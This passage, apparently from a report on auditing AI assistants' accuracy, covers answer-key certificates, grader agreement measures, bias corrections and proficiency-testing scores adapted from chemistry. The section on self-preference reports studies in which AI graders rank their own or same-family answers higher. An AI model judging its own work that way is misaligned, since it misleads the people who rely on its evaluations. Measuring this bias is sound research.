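Before the test, the auditor can publish a cryptographic hash of the full question file, including the answer keys. The hash is a short code that would change if anyone edited the file. After retiring the questions, the auditor releases the file so that outsiders can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody altered the keys after seeing the results. A matching hash doesn't show that the keys were right, and whoever holds the questions must still keep them secret from the vendors.

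### A sample certificate

Here is what a certificate might look like for Arizona's deadline for fixing a mismatched ballot signature, which most models in ISD's test got wrong. The deadline is real, but the checks and percentages are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AZ-017, version 1 |
| Question | "I live in Arizona. What is the last day I can fix a signature mismatch on my mail-in ballot for the November 2026 general election?" |
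| Reference answer | Sunday 8 November 2026, five calendar days after the election |
| Also correct | "Five calendar days after election day" |
| Partly correct | "Five days after the election", with no date and no mention of calendar days |
| Wrong | "Five business days" or 10 November, which follow the old rule |
| Optional details | How to contact the county recorder |
| Declining | A referral to the county recorder with no deadline counts as not attempted |
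| Scope | Arizona; mismatched signatures on mail-in ballots only |
| Traceability | State election law, confirmed in the state's official guidance |
| Characterisation | Two researchers found the answer separately, one in the law and one in the guidance |
| Homogeneity | Ten Arizona voters all understood the question in the same way |
| Stability | Staff check for new laws and court rulings the day before each test session |
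| Probability that the key is wrong | 1% (95% range 0.3% to 3.6%) |
| Known doubts | The deadline is a Sunday, and some county offices may have short opening hours |
| Issue and expiry | 1 September 2026; expires on 8 November 2026 or when the rule changes |
| Disclosure | Secret until expiry, public afterwards |

In this example, the auditor rechecked 200 randomly chosen certificates and found two wrong keys, or 1%. A single key is either right or wrong, so the 1% describes how often this procedure produces wrong keys.

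If a court changed the deadline on 1 October, the auditor would withdraw this version and issue another. The September grades would stand, because the old answer was correct when the assistants gave it.

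## How far graders agree

The grader can misjudge whether a reply matches the reference answer even when that answer is right, so auditors need to check the grader as they would any other measuring instrument.

### What a panel of raters can distinguish

Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) examined human raters as a measuring instrument in *Metrology for AI*. WS353 is a set of 353 word pairs that 13 to 16 raters had scored for similarity from 0 to 10. Researchers used it to test software that estimates word similarity. They reported the correlation between the software's ranking of the pairs and the ranking by the raters' average scores. Four published systems had scored between 0.74 and 0.84, which looked like clear progress.

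Welty and colleagues recalculated the correlations against each rater separately. Each system's correlation varied so much between raters (a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.13) that no difference between systems was statistically significant. They concluded that WS353 could not distinguish the four systems.

That probably goes too far. Their test appears to treat each system's results as coming from different raters, although the same people's ratings were used for all four. A rater with eccentric views lowers every system's score, and comparing the systems rater by rater would remove that effect. Welty and colleagues also collected new ratings twice, and the four systems kept the same order both times, but their scores fell sharply. In the second repeat, the best system scored 0.67, below the worst system's original score of 0.74.

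The same is likely true of audits. If one panel grades every assistant, its ranking may be sound even though its error rates aren't comparable with another panel's. Agreement within a panel is little help in detecting this difference between panels. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, was 0.59 for the original raters and 0.59 and 0.52 for the new ones.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

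Raw agreement is the share of items on which two graders reach the same verdict. It can be misleading, because two graders who pass nearly everything will usually agree even if they never find the same error. Cohen's kappa, which *DeepSurvey* (2026) and many other papers on model graders report, allows for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each grader gave verdicts at their usual rates without looking at the items. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level expected by chance.

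Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, provides a striking example. A model rewrote consumers' complaints about financial companies in various styles, with instructions to keep every fact. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2 then compared the rewrites with the originals and flagged factual changes that could affect the outcome. The two graders agreed on 84.5% of the rewrites, but kappa was only 0.16. Claude flagged 3.3% of them and GPT-5.2 flagged 11.7%. The published rates are enough to fill in the whole table:

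| | GPT-5.2 flagged | GPT-5.2 passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude flagged | 1.8% | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| Claude passed | 9.9% | 86.8% | 96.7% |
| Total | 11.7% | 88.3% | 100% |

In this table the graders agree on 88.6% of rewrites. If they flagged rewrites at random at the same rates, they would agree on 0.033 × 0.117 + 0.967 × 0.883, or 85.8%. Kappa is therefore (0.886 − 0.858)/(1 − 0.858), or about 0.20. This differs slightly from the published 0.16 because Priest weighted the flag rates to represent all the complaints but calculated agreement and kappa without the weights.

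No person checked the rewrites, so nobody knows which grader was closer to the truth. An auditor could report a rate of 1.8% if both graders had to raise a flag, 3.3% or 11.7% if one particular grader had to, or 13.2% if a flag from either was enough. Priest warns that the true rate could be below 1.8% or above 13.2%.

Both graders had passed a validity check, flagging 98% to 99% of test edits that deliberately strengthened or weakened a complaint's facts. Including all the edits and other texts raises kappa to 0.46. Graders' performance on obvious planted errors is evidently a poor guide to how well they agree on subtle ones.

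Kappa also depends on how common errors are. Suppose two graders each catch 90% of wrong answers and wrongly reject 5% of correct ones, and their mistakes are independent:

| True error rate | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 0.72 |
| 15% | 89% | 0.63 |
| 5% | 90% | 0.41 |

The graders are equally good in every row, but kappa falls as the assistant improves. An auditor should therefore publish the full two-by-two table so readers can calculate whichever measure they want.

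### Model graders compared with people

Model graders agree with humans more on short factual answers than on longer ones. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a model grader agreed with a human annotator on 98% to 100% of answers, depending on the type of question. On open questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, *BLUEX v2* (2026) reports 87% to 89.5% agreement between a model and two human reviewers, who agreed with each other on 94.5% of the verdicts. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) found a kappa of only 0.14 between GPT-5.4 and human raters on the correctness of a chatbot's answers to students' questions about policies.

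Measured agreement also depends on the human standard used. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. In one study, a grader matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

The graders in *BLUEX v2* and *Unjamming Deferrals* were too lenient, but the model grader in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) was too strict with GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. It marked 37.9% of them wrong, while people marked 28.0% wrong. In most of the disagreements, the grader rejected an answer that people accepted, sometimes because the answer was correct but not specific enough.

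Gaps in the reference answers can also make a grader too strict. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, tested graders on short factual answers that people had checked independently. A model grading from the reference answers alone accepted about 3% of the wrong answers but rejected about 20% of the correct ones. The sample was stratified by whether the original reference-based labels had accepted the answer, so the 20% may not apply to an ordinary audit. The paper's own grader, which also uses a short note of facts retrieved from Wikipedia, rejected only 8% of correct answers but accepted 7% of wrong ones and cost about four times as much.

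Agreement between model and human graders on human writing may not hold for an assistant's answers. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of German legal reasoning, model and human grades for reaching the correct result correlated at 0.76 on solutions written by people and 0.62 on those written by models.

### Do models favour their own answers?

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked it.

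This comparison keeps the answer fixed, which matters because a model that ranks itself first may have written the best answer. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above the alternatives in 99.4% of comparisons, but the other models also tended to rank its answers highly. Its bias on the fixed-answer measure was just under one place, compared with nearly three for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found a similar preference for answers from the same model family in *Who Judges Matters*. They used four older open-weight families and never let a model judge its own answers. A family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. Familiar wording may be part of the reason, since models could predict text from their own family more easily, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

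Experiments disagree on whether models favour their own output. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight models favoured their own output, nine marked it down and three were close to neutral. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong pattern of self-preference among its three graders. Ansari and colleagues asked for an overall clinical ranking, which depends more on the grader's judgement than checking a date against a reference answer does. Their review by doctors is incomplete, so it isn't clear whether models overrate their own answers or other models underrate them. Auditors should measure self-preference in their chosen grader on the audit task instead of assuming a figure from another study.

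### How grading errors change an error rate

A grader's sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. Its specificity is the share of correct answers that it marks correct. The answers marked wrong consist of real errors that the grader caught and correct answers that it rejected, so:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95:

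- A true rate of 5% gives 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.25%.
- A true rate of 15% gives 0.90 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85 = 17.75%.

More than half of the errors counted against the better assistant are false alarms, and the 10-point gap shrinks to 8.5 points. Grading errors multiply any gap by Youden's *J* (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.85 here.

The results in *Beyond Case Law* imply that the grader had a sensitivity of 27.1/28.0, or 97%, and a specificity of 61.2/72.0, or 85%. With that grader, an assistant that never made a mistake would appear to have an error rate of 15%.

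Solving the equation for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which its inventors published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the better assistant, (0.0925 − 0.05)/0.85 returns the true 5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for model graders.

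The correction makes the result less certain, however, because the auditor has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of answers that experts have also graded. Suppose the audit has 500 answers, and the experts grade a separate 200, of which 180 are correct and 20 wrong. The standard error of the observed 9.25% is 1.3 percentage points, but the standard error of the corrected 5% is about 2.4 points. Most of the increase comes from uncertainty about specificity, which is estimated from the correct answers, so the calibration set needs plenty of them when an assistant is fairly reliable.

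### The automated grader in the AI Overviews study

The *New York Times* commissioned Oumi to study Google's AI Overviews, and the study shows why these error rates need to be published. In its article, which the Miami Herald reprinted as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the newspaper warned that the AI system doing the checking can make mistakes.

Google and others objected to the use of an AI grader. Oumi replied that researchers can draw sound conclusions from uncertain measurements if they estimate the uncertainty. It said GPT-5 had graded whether each overview was correct, although it called the grader GPT-4 later in the same post. Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked whether the linked pages supported each claim. Staff then checked a small sample of both models' verdicts by hand.

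Oumi is right in principle, but its post gives no error rates for the GPT grader, so readers can't correct the share of overviews marked wrong in February (9%) for grading mistakes. The only published check covers HallOumi on 25 accurate overviews. A check of that size would also be too small for the GPT grader, because even if the grader made no mistakes on 25 correct answers, its false-alarm rate could be as high as about 11%.

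The improvement between October and February is more certain. For grading mistakes alone to explain the fall in the error rate from 15% to 9%, the share of correct overviews that the grader rejected would have had to fall by 6 or 7 percentage points. That seems unlikely unless the newer overviews were written very differently.

The finding that 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported is more sensitive to grading errors, because every claim in an overview has to pass. If HallOumi wrongly rejected 3% of supported claims, an overview with ten supported claims would fail about 26% of the time.

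### When the correction fails

If the observed rate is lower than the grader's estimated false-alarm rate, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a negative estimate. With the numbers above, an observed 4% becomes −1.2%. The formula also requires a grader that does better than chance, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out. Because the formula divides by *J*, it magnifies small errors as *J* approaches zero.

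For audits, the most serious failure is a grader being harsher on one assistant's style. In the earlier example, P and Q both had a true error rate of 12%, but the grader wrongly rejected 2% of P's correct answers and 6% of Q's, so their observed error rates were 12.6% and 16.1%. If the auditor corrects both rates with the shared sensitivity of 0.90 and the average specificity of 0.96, the results are 10.0% and 14.0%, and the false gap grows from 3.5 points to 4.1. Using the grader's specificity for each assistant would bring both back to 12%.

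Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows this happening with real models. On the biology questions of a multiple-choice test, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Two model graders were both too harsh on Gemma and too lenient on Qwen:

| Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
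| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 points | −21.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 points | −6.6 points |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 points | +13.7 points |

The shared correction made a wrong result much worse, and its confidence intervals excluded zero. Separate calibration avoided this false confidence, but its intervals were too wide to be useful. With Mistral Large as the grader, the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points.

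PPI++, which found the right direction but overstated the lead, starts from the experts' grades and uses the model's grades to adjust them:

corrected rate = experts' rate on the sample + *λ* × (grader's rate on all answers − grader's rate on the sample)

Suppose experts mark 12% of a random sample of Q's answers wrong, while the grader marks 17% of the same sample and 16.1% of all Q's answers wrong. If the grader's weight, *λ*, is 1, the corrected rate is 12 + 16.1 − 17, or 11.1%. PPI++ chooses *λ* to reduce the variance, so a poor grader gets a weight close to zero and the result depends almost entirely on the experts. This makes PPI++ a safer default than Rogan–Gladen for comparing assistants, if the auditor can afford expert grades for each one.

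Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference in *J* between models, with confidence intervals. A difference can go undetected if the calibration set is small. Experts would need to grade about 370 correct answers from each assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between false-alarm rates of 2% and 6%, as for P and Q.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves |
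|---|---|---|
| Blinding (hiding vendors' names) | Preference for a brand | Preference for a style; general strictness |
| Double grading | Measuring how often graders differ | Mistakes that both graders make |
| Adjudication by a third grader | Mistakes that only one grader makes | Mistakes that both graders make |
| Separate calibration for each assistant | Bias towards or against an assistant | Experts' own mistakes; high cost |
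| Mixed panel | Dependence on one person or model family | Mistakes the whole panel shares |

Blinding takes little effort, and the BBC and the EBU used it for their human graders. But it does little to reduce models' preference for their own answers. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names for 200 questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so the names were evidently not the cause. Auditors could also remove formatting that identifies an assistant, although rewriting the answers would risk changing facts, as Priest's rewrites did.

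Double grading is useful only if the auditor publishes the result, which ISD did not do. A third grader can then be worth adding. If two graders each have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and the assistant's true error rate is 5%, they will disagree on about 50 of 500 answers. Having an equally good third grader settle those lowers the observed error rate from 9.25% to about 5.5%. This assumes the graders make mistakes independently, but graders working from the same incomplete reference answer will tend to reject the same correct replies.

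For that reason, people should also check some answers on which the graders agree, including answers that passed. The EBU's project teams did not recheck answers that passed. Feng and colleagues used a better design. People graded all 167 answers on which the new grader had disagreed with any of three other model graders, plus a random 233 of the remaining 831. Each of the 233 counted for about 3.6 answers in the results. Two people independently graded each of these 400 answers (kappa 0.74), and a third settled the 44 disagreements.

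Mixing model families makes a panel less dependent on any one of them, but the choice of mix also affects the results. Awuni and colleagues found that moving away from a balanced panel changed 18.5% of outcomes. *CAREBench* weighted three models by how well they had matched human grades, which raised the panel's agreement with people, measured by kappa, from 0.50 to 0.55.

Excluding each vendor's own model when grading its assistant gives every assistant a different panel, and some panels will be stricter than others. It is safer to use the same panel of models for every assistant and have people grade a random sample of each assistant's answers, without seeing the vendor's name or the models' verdicts.

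## Scoring a proficiency-testing round

Calibrating a grader against experts shows how one audit team errs. An auditor round scores several teams on the same saved answers. Chemists have standard formulas for this kind of scoring. ISO (2015) sets them out in ISO 13528, the statistical companion to ISO/IEC 17043, and ISO (2022) keeps the same scores in the current edition. In *The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories*, Thompson, Ellison and Wood (2006) chose a smaller set of methods for the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) and advised against several that ISO permits.

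### The assigned value and the allowed spread

The organiser needs two numbers before it can score anyone. One is the assigned value, *X*. ISO describes five ways of finding it, and each has a rough equivalent in an auditor round:

| Source of the assigned value | Lead in water | Saved AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | The weight of lead added to pure water | Errors planted in correct answers |
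| Certified reference material | Water that already has a certificate | Answers with certified verdicts from earlier work |
| One reference laboratory | A laboratory with a very precise method | One expert team that checks every answer |
| Expert consensus | Several expert laboratories | A panel of subject experts |
| Participant consensus | The middle of the reported results | The middle of the teams' error rates |

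The advantage of formulation is that the organiser knows exactly what it added. But ISO warns that a pure substance added to a sample is often easier to extract than the same substance occurring naturally. Priest's results suggest that planted errors may likewise be easier to catch than real ones. Participant consensus costs nothing extra and is the most common choice in chemistry, where Thompson and colleagues say it is usually very close to independent reference values.

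The other number is the standard deviation for proficiency assessment, *σ*, which is the spread the organiser will allow among competent participants. Thompson and colleagues want it to describe how laboratories ought to perform, given what their customers need. If the organiser calculates *σ* from the participants' own results instead, about 95% of them will get an acceptable score in every round, even if they all perform badly. A *σ* calculated this way also changes from round to round. ISO notes that with 20 participants, an estimated standard deviation can easily be 30% too high or too low.

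Chemists who can't agree on a value for *σ* can use the Horwitz curve, an empirical formula that predicts the spread between laboratories from the concentration of the substance. AI auditing has no comparable empirical record, so the organiser has to base *σ* on how people will use the results. Suppose *σ* is 3 percentage points, and a reader compares one auditor's error rate for assistant P with another auditor's rate for assistant Q. Even if both auditors are competent, grading differences alone give the gap a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or 4.2 points, so a 4-point gap would mean very little. A *σ* of 3 may be good enough for finding teams with serious faults, but readers who want to compare results across auditors need something closer to 1.

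### Four scores and their limits

In the formulas below, *x* is a participant's result, *u* is a standard uncertainty, and *U* is an expanded uncertainty, usually twice *u*.

| Score | Formula | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| z | (*x* − *X*)/*σ* | Judging a result against the allowed spread |
| z-prime (z′) | (*x* − *X*)/√(*σ*² + *u*(*X*)²) | The same, when the assigned value is itself uncertain |
| zeta (ζ) | (*x* − *X*)/√(*u*(*x*)² + *u*(*X*)²) | Checking the participant's own stated uncertainty |
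| E*ₙ* | (*x* − *X*)/√(*U*(*x*)² + *U*(*X*)²) | The same, mainly for calibration laboratories |

For the first three, a score between −2 and 2 is acceptable, one between 2 and 3 in absolute value is a warning, and one of 3 or more in absolute value requires action. For E*ₙ*, the limit is 1. The limits of 2 and 3 come from the normal distribution. A participant with no bias and a standard deviation of exactly *σ* would score outside ±2 about 5% of the time and outside ±3 about 0.3% of the time. A single warning is therefore little cause for concern. If eight such participants take part, the chance that at least one scores outside ±2 is about 31%.

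An organiser can use plain z-scores if the uncertainty of the assigned value, *u*(*X*), is below 0.3*σ*. That uncertainty then adds less than a tenth to the variance, which hardly affects the scores. Above that limit, ISO's options include finding a better assigned value, using z-prime scores or warning participants.

Thompson and colleagues recommend against z-prime because its scores look normal and hide that the assigned value was too uncertain. They prefer to label the z-scores "provisional", and to withhold them if *u*(*X*)²/*σ*² exceeds a limit the organiser sets between 0.1 and 0.5. Publishing *u*(*X*) next to every z-prime score would address most of their objection.

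They also advise organisers against routinely issuing zeta scores. A large zeta can come from a big error or from a small error with an understated uncertainty, and the organiser can't tell what uncertainty a participant's customers need. Zeta scores seem more useful for AI auditors, because many of them publish error rates with no uncertainty and a zeta score would give them a reason to work one out.

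### Averages that resist outliers

When the organiser calculates the assigned value from the participants' results, one very bad result can distort it. Robust statistics limit this effect, and the simplest robust average is the median. To estimate the spread, the organiser takes each result's distance from the median, finds the median of those distances and multiplies it by 1.483. The multiplier makes this estimate match the ordinary standard deviation when the results follow a normal distribution.

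ISO's Algorithm A uses more of the information in the data. It starts from these two values and then repeats three steps:

1. Set limits 1.5 robust standard deviations either side of the robust average.
2. Move any result outside the limits to the nearest limit.
3. Recalculate the average and the standard deviation from the adjusted results, multiplying the standard deviation by 1.134 to make up for the trimming.

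Algorithm A stops when the third significant figure no longer changes. It works best when fewer than about 20% of the results are outliers, and ISO offers more complicated methods for messier data.

For a robust average of *p* results with robust standard deviation *s*, ISO estimates the standard uncertainty as 1.25 × *s*/√*p*. The factor of 1.25 is included because a median varies more from sample to sample than a mean does. Thompson and colleagues leave the factor out because they treat the estimate only as a rough guide.

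### A round with eight audit teams

Suppose eight audit teams grade the same 300 saved answers. The organiser has set *σ* at 3 points and uses the median as the assigned value.

| Team | Answers marked wrong | Error rate | z | z′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 12% | −1.17 | −1.11 |
| 2 | 42 | 14% | −0.50 | −0.48 |
| 3 | 45 | 15% | −0.17 | −0.16 |
| 4 | 45 | 15% | −0.17 | −0.16 |
| 5 | 48 | 16% | 0.17 | 0.16 |
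| 6 | 51 | 17% | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 57 | 19% | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| 8 | 93 | 31% | 5.17 | 4.91 |

The median is 15.5%, halfway between 15 and 16. The distances from it, sorted, are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 15.5 points. Their median is 1.5, so the robust standard deviation is 1.483 × 1.5, or about 2.2 points. The uncertainty of the assigned value is 1.25 × 2.22/√8, or 0.98 points. This just exceeds 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so the organiser uses z-prime. The denominator becomes √(3² + 0.98²), or 3.16, and Team 8 scores 15.5/3.16 = 4.9.

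The ordinary mean of the eight results is 17.4% and their standard deviation is 5.9 points. If the organiser had used these as *X* and *σ*, Team 8 would have scored much lower, at 2.3, which is only a warning, because its own result inflates both numbers.

The choice between robust methods matters less here. Algorithm A gives an average of 16.1% and a spread of 3.2 points, so Team 8's z-prime is 4.5. Thompson and colleagues would first remove any result more than 50% away from the median, which excludes Team 8 from the consensus. The other seven results have a robust average of 15.4%, and *u*(*X*)²/*σ*² is 0.101, just over their limit of 0.1, so they would issue Team 8 a provisional z-score of 5.2.

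Using z-prime instead of the z-score could change the result for a team closer to the action limit. With the same assigned value and uncertainty, a team reporting 24.7% would get a z-score of 3.07, which calls for action, but a z-prime of 2.91, which is only a warning.

Zeta scores can also show that a team has understated its uncertainty. Suppose Team 1 states a standard uncertainty of 0.5 points for its 12%. Its z-prime score of −1.1 means the result is close enough for the organiser's purposes, but its zeta score of −3.5/√(0.5² + 0.98²), or −3.2, means the stated uncertainty is too small.

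Eight teams are too few for a consensus. Thompson and colleagues consider its uncertainty undesirably high with fewer than about 15 participants. With the same spread, ten teams would have brought the uncertainty below 0.9. Grading more answers would not have helped in the same way. The usual sampling error for 300 answers, about 2 points, does not affect these scores because every team graded the same 300.

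### What the organiser and Team 8 do next

A score of 4.9 shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. The organiser should first look for a blunder, such as a swapped file or a count entered as a percentage. Thompson and colleagues don't let participants correct or withdraw a submitted result, because calculating and reporting are part of what the round tests. The organiser can still exclude an obvious blunder from the consensus.

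The organiser can then compare verdicts answer by answer, which isn't possible in a chemistry test that yields a single concentration. Suppose 44 of Team 8's 93 flags are on replies where the assistant declined to answer. The team evidently counted refusals as errors, and without those flags it has 49, or 16%. If the instructions were unclear about how to score refusals, the organiser should rewrite them before the next round.

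If the comparison doesn't explain the result, Team 8 should work through the steps that Thompson and colleagues recommend to laboratories:

1. Check the records of the original session for mistakes in copying, settings or calculation.
2. Grade the 300 answers again as part of the next ordinary batch. If the new result is acceptable, the cause was probably a one-off.
3. If the result is still poor, grade answers from earlier rounds for which verdicts are available.
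4. If only the current set causes trouble, look for something unusual about it, such as a subject the grader handles badly. If every set does, the grading method is at fault.

A fault in the method also means the team's routine checks failed. A laboratory normally includes a control sample in every batch, and an audit team can do the same with a few dozen answers whose verdicts it knows. The team should have seen a doubled error rate on those answers long before the organiser's report arrived.

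Teams 1 to 7 have less to do, and the organiser should not rank them. A team's rank varies more between rounds than its score does, and Thompson and colleagues say it isn't valid to claim that a laboratory with a score of 0.3 in one round is better than one with 1.7. Small scores do matter if they keep the same sign over several rounds. A participant can check this by adding up its scores from *n* rounds and dividing by √*n*. If Team 7 scored 1.1 in eight consecutive rounds, the result would be 8.8/√8, or 3.1. That would be good evidence that the team is too strict, even though none of its scores reached the warning limit.

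The organiser should keep separate scores for different kinds of question, because a team that grades medical answers badly and everything else well could still have a respectable average.

### When the outlier is right

The problem may lie with the seven other teams rather than with Team 8. They may all use the same AI model as a grader, and that model may miss errors that take specialist knowledge to spot. Thompson and colleagues describe a similar case in chemistry, in which most laboratories use a method with an unrecognised flaw, and the minority that have found a way round it get the bad scores. They say this is unusual and most likely with new substances or materials, but it may be more common in AI grading, which is new everywhere.

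Suppose an expert panel checks all 300 answers and finds errors in 84, or 28%. If about six of the panel's verdicts are wrong, with mistakes equally likely in either direction, the standard uncertainty is about √6/300, or 0.8 points. ISO tells organisers to compare a consensus with any independent value they have, and to investigate if the two differ by more than twice the uncertainty of the difference. Here the difference is 12.5 points and its uncertainty is √(0.98² + 0.8²), or 1.3 points.

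With the panel's 28% as the assigned value, Team 8 scores (31 − 28)/3 = 1.0, Team 7 scores −3.0, and Teams 1 to 6 do worse, which reverses the round's verdict. The original eight results could not have revealed this, because the 0.98 points of uncertainty in the consensus reflect only how much the teams differ and don't include any error that most of them share.

For small groups, ISO cites guidance that the assigned value should come from reliable independent measurements and that *σ* should not come from the spread in a single round. An auditor round will rarely have more than a dozen participants, so the organiser should follow this guidance. The organiser can still publish the consensus as a check on the panel.

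### The 0.3 rules for test items

ISO applies the factor of 0.3 to the test items as well. In a chemical round, the bottles should differ from one another by a standard deviation of no more than 0.3*σ*. To check, the organiser picks at least ten at random and has a laboratory measure each one twice, in random order. Differences between the two measurements of one bottle show the measurement noise, and the organiser subtracts its contribution from the variance between bottles:

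variance between bottles = variance of the bottle averages − (variance of a single measurement)/2

In one example from Thompson and colleagues, copper measurements from 12 packets of soya flour had a variance of 0.116 for the packet averages and 0.061 for single measurements. The standard deviation between packets was therefore √(0.116 − 0.0305), or 0.29 parts per million. With *σ* at 1.14, this was below the limit of 0.34, so the flour passed.

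If every team gets the same file of saved AI answers, the round automatically meets the limit on variation between samples. It can fail if the organiser tries to save work by giving each team its own random 300 answers from a larger collection. At an overall error rate of 15.5%, the samples' error rates would have a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points, more than twice the 0.9 allowed. Each team would need about 1,600 answers to meet the limit.

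Live testing has a similar problem. If every team puts the same 300 questions to the assistant once, they will get different answers. With the within-question variance of 0.0475 used in earlier examples, the teams' true error rates would have a standard deviation of √(0.0475/300), or 1.3 percentage points. Running each question twice would reduce this to 0.89 points, just inside the limit, provided the vendor changed nothing in the meantime.

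For stability, ISO lets the average measurement change by up to 0.3*σ* between the start and end of a round, while Thompson and colleagues suggest a limit of 0.1*σ*. The verdict on a saved answer can change during a round if, for example, a law changes and the rules say to judge answers by the current facts. With 300 answers and *σ* at 3 percentage points, ISO's limit allows two verdicts to change in the same direction, and the stricter limit allows none. An organiser can prevent most of these changes by telling teams to judge each answer by the facts on the day it was collected.

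If the test items break these rules, the organiser can add the extra doubt to the uncertainty of the assigned value:

*u*(*X*)² = *u*(characterisation)² + *u*(homogeneity)² + *u*(transport)² + *u*(stability)²

### Assistants as participants

The scores penalise deviations in both directions. This suits auditors, whose measured error rates can be too high or too low, but works less well when the assistants are the participants, because a lower error rate is always better for them. If the organiser scored assistants against their median of 15% with *σ* at 3 points, an excellent assistant with an error rate of 5% would get a z-score of −3.3 and would have to take corrective action. A fixed maximum error rate, chosen for the intended use, makes more sense.

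The organiser could instead take the consensus answer to each question as correct and mark down any assistant that disagrees. ISO allows the most common answer as the assigned value for categorical results, if the report includes the share of participants who gave it. For assistants, this would be a serious mistake. In ISD's election test, scoring by consensus would have made Arizona's old signature deadline the correct answer, because five of the six models gave it, and marked Gemini wrong.

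Assistants learn from much of the same text and search many of the same web pages, so they can make the same mistakes, like laboratories that share a flawed method. Suppose five assistants each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, at least three will be wrong on only 0.9% of questions, and the majority vote would make a good answer key. But if half of each assistant's mistakes come from outdated pages that all five rely on, the majority is wrong on at least 5% of questions, and scoring against it marks every assistant correct on the shared mistakes.

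Assigned values for assistants must therefore come from independent sources, as described for reference answers. Agreement among assistants still helps in deciding which reference answers to recheck.

### Right-or-wrong results

A team can report the correct error rate even when many of its verdicts are wrong, because missed errors and false flags can cancel out. Suppose 45 of the 300 answers are wrong. A team that finds 22 of them and wrongly flags 23 correct answers reports the correct rate of 15%. Its z-score is 0, although it missed more than half the errors.

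Scoring each verdict with a z-score doesn't work either. If a flag is coded as 1 and a pass as 0, and 90% of competent graders would flag a certain answer, the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.3. A grader who passes the answer gets a score of (0 − 0.9)/0.3 = −3.0, which calls for action, although one competent grader in ten would do the same. If only half of competent graders would flag the answer, the score is always 1 or −1, so no verdict can cause concern.

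ISO treats such results separately. The organiser can count exact matches with the assigned value, or give penalty points according to how serious each mistake is. In ISO's medical example, a laboratory gets 0 for identifying a microbe correctly, 1 for a mistake that wouldn't change the treatment and 3 for one that would. A round for auditors could give 1 penalty point for missing a wrong middle name and 3 for missing a wrong voting deadline.

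Food microbiologists needed measures of repeatability and reproducibility for tests that only show whether a bacterium is present. *Analysing collaborative trials for qualitative microbiological methods* (Langton, Chevennement and colleagues, 2002) proposed two. Accordance is the probability that one laboratory gets the same result twice from identical material. Concordance is the probability that two different laboratories get the same result from identical material. The International Seed Testing Association offers a calculator for both, for use in proficiency tests as well as method trials.

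Take one saved answer that contains a real error, and suppose four teams each grade it five times in fresh sessions:

| Team | Times flagged | Matching pairs of runs | Accordance | Probability of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 4 of 5 | 6 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| All | 15 of 20 | 32 of 40 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

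Five runs make ten pairs. Team 3's four flags match one another in six pairs, and its single pass matches none of them, so its accordance is 0.6. Concordance compares every run with every run from the other teams. Teams 1 and 2 match in all 25 of their pairs, and each matches Team 3 in 20 pairs and Team 4 in five. Teams 3 and 4 match in eight. That makes 83 matches in 150 pairs, a concordance of 0.55.

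Langton and colleagues compare the two with the concordance odds ratio:

(accordance × (1 − concordance))/(concordance × (1 − accordance))

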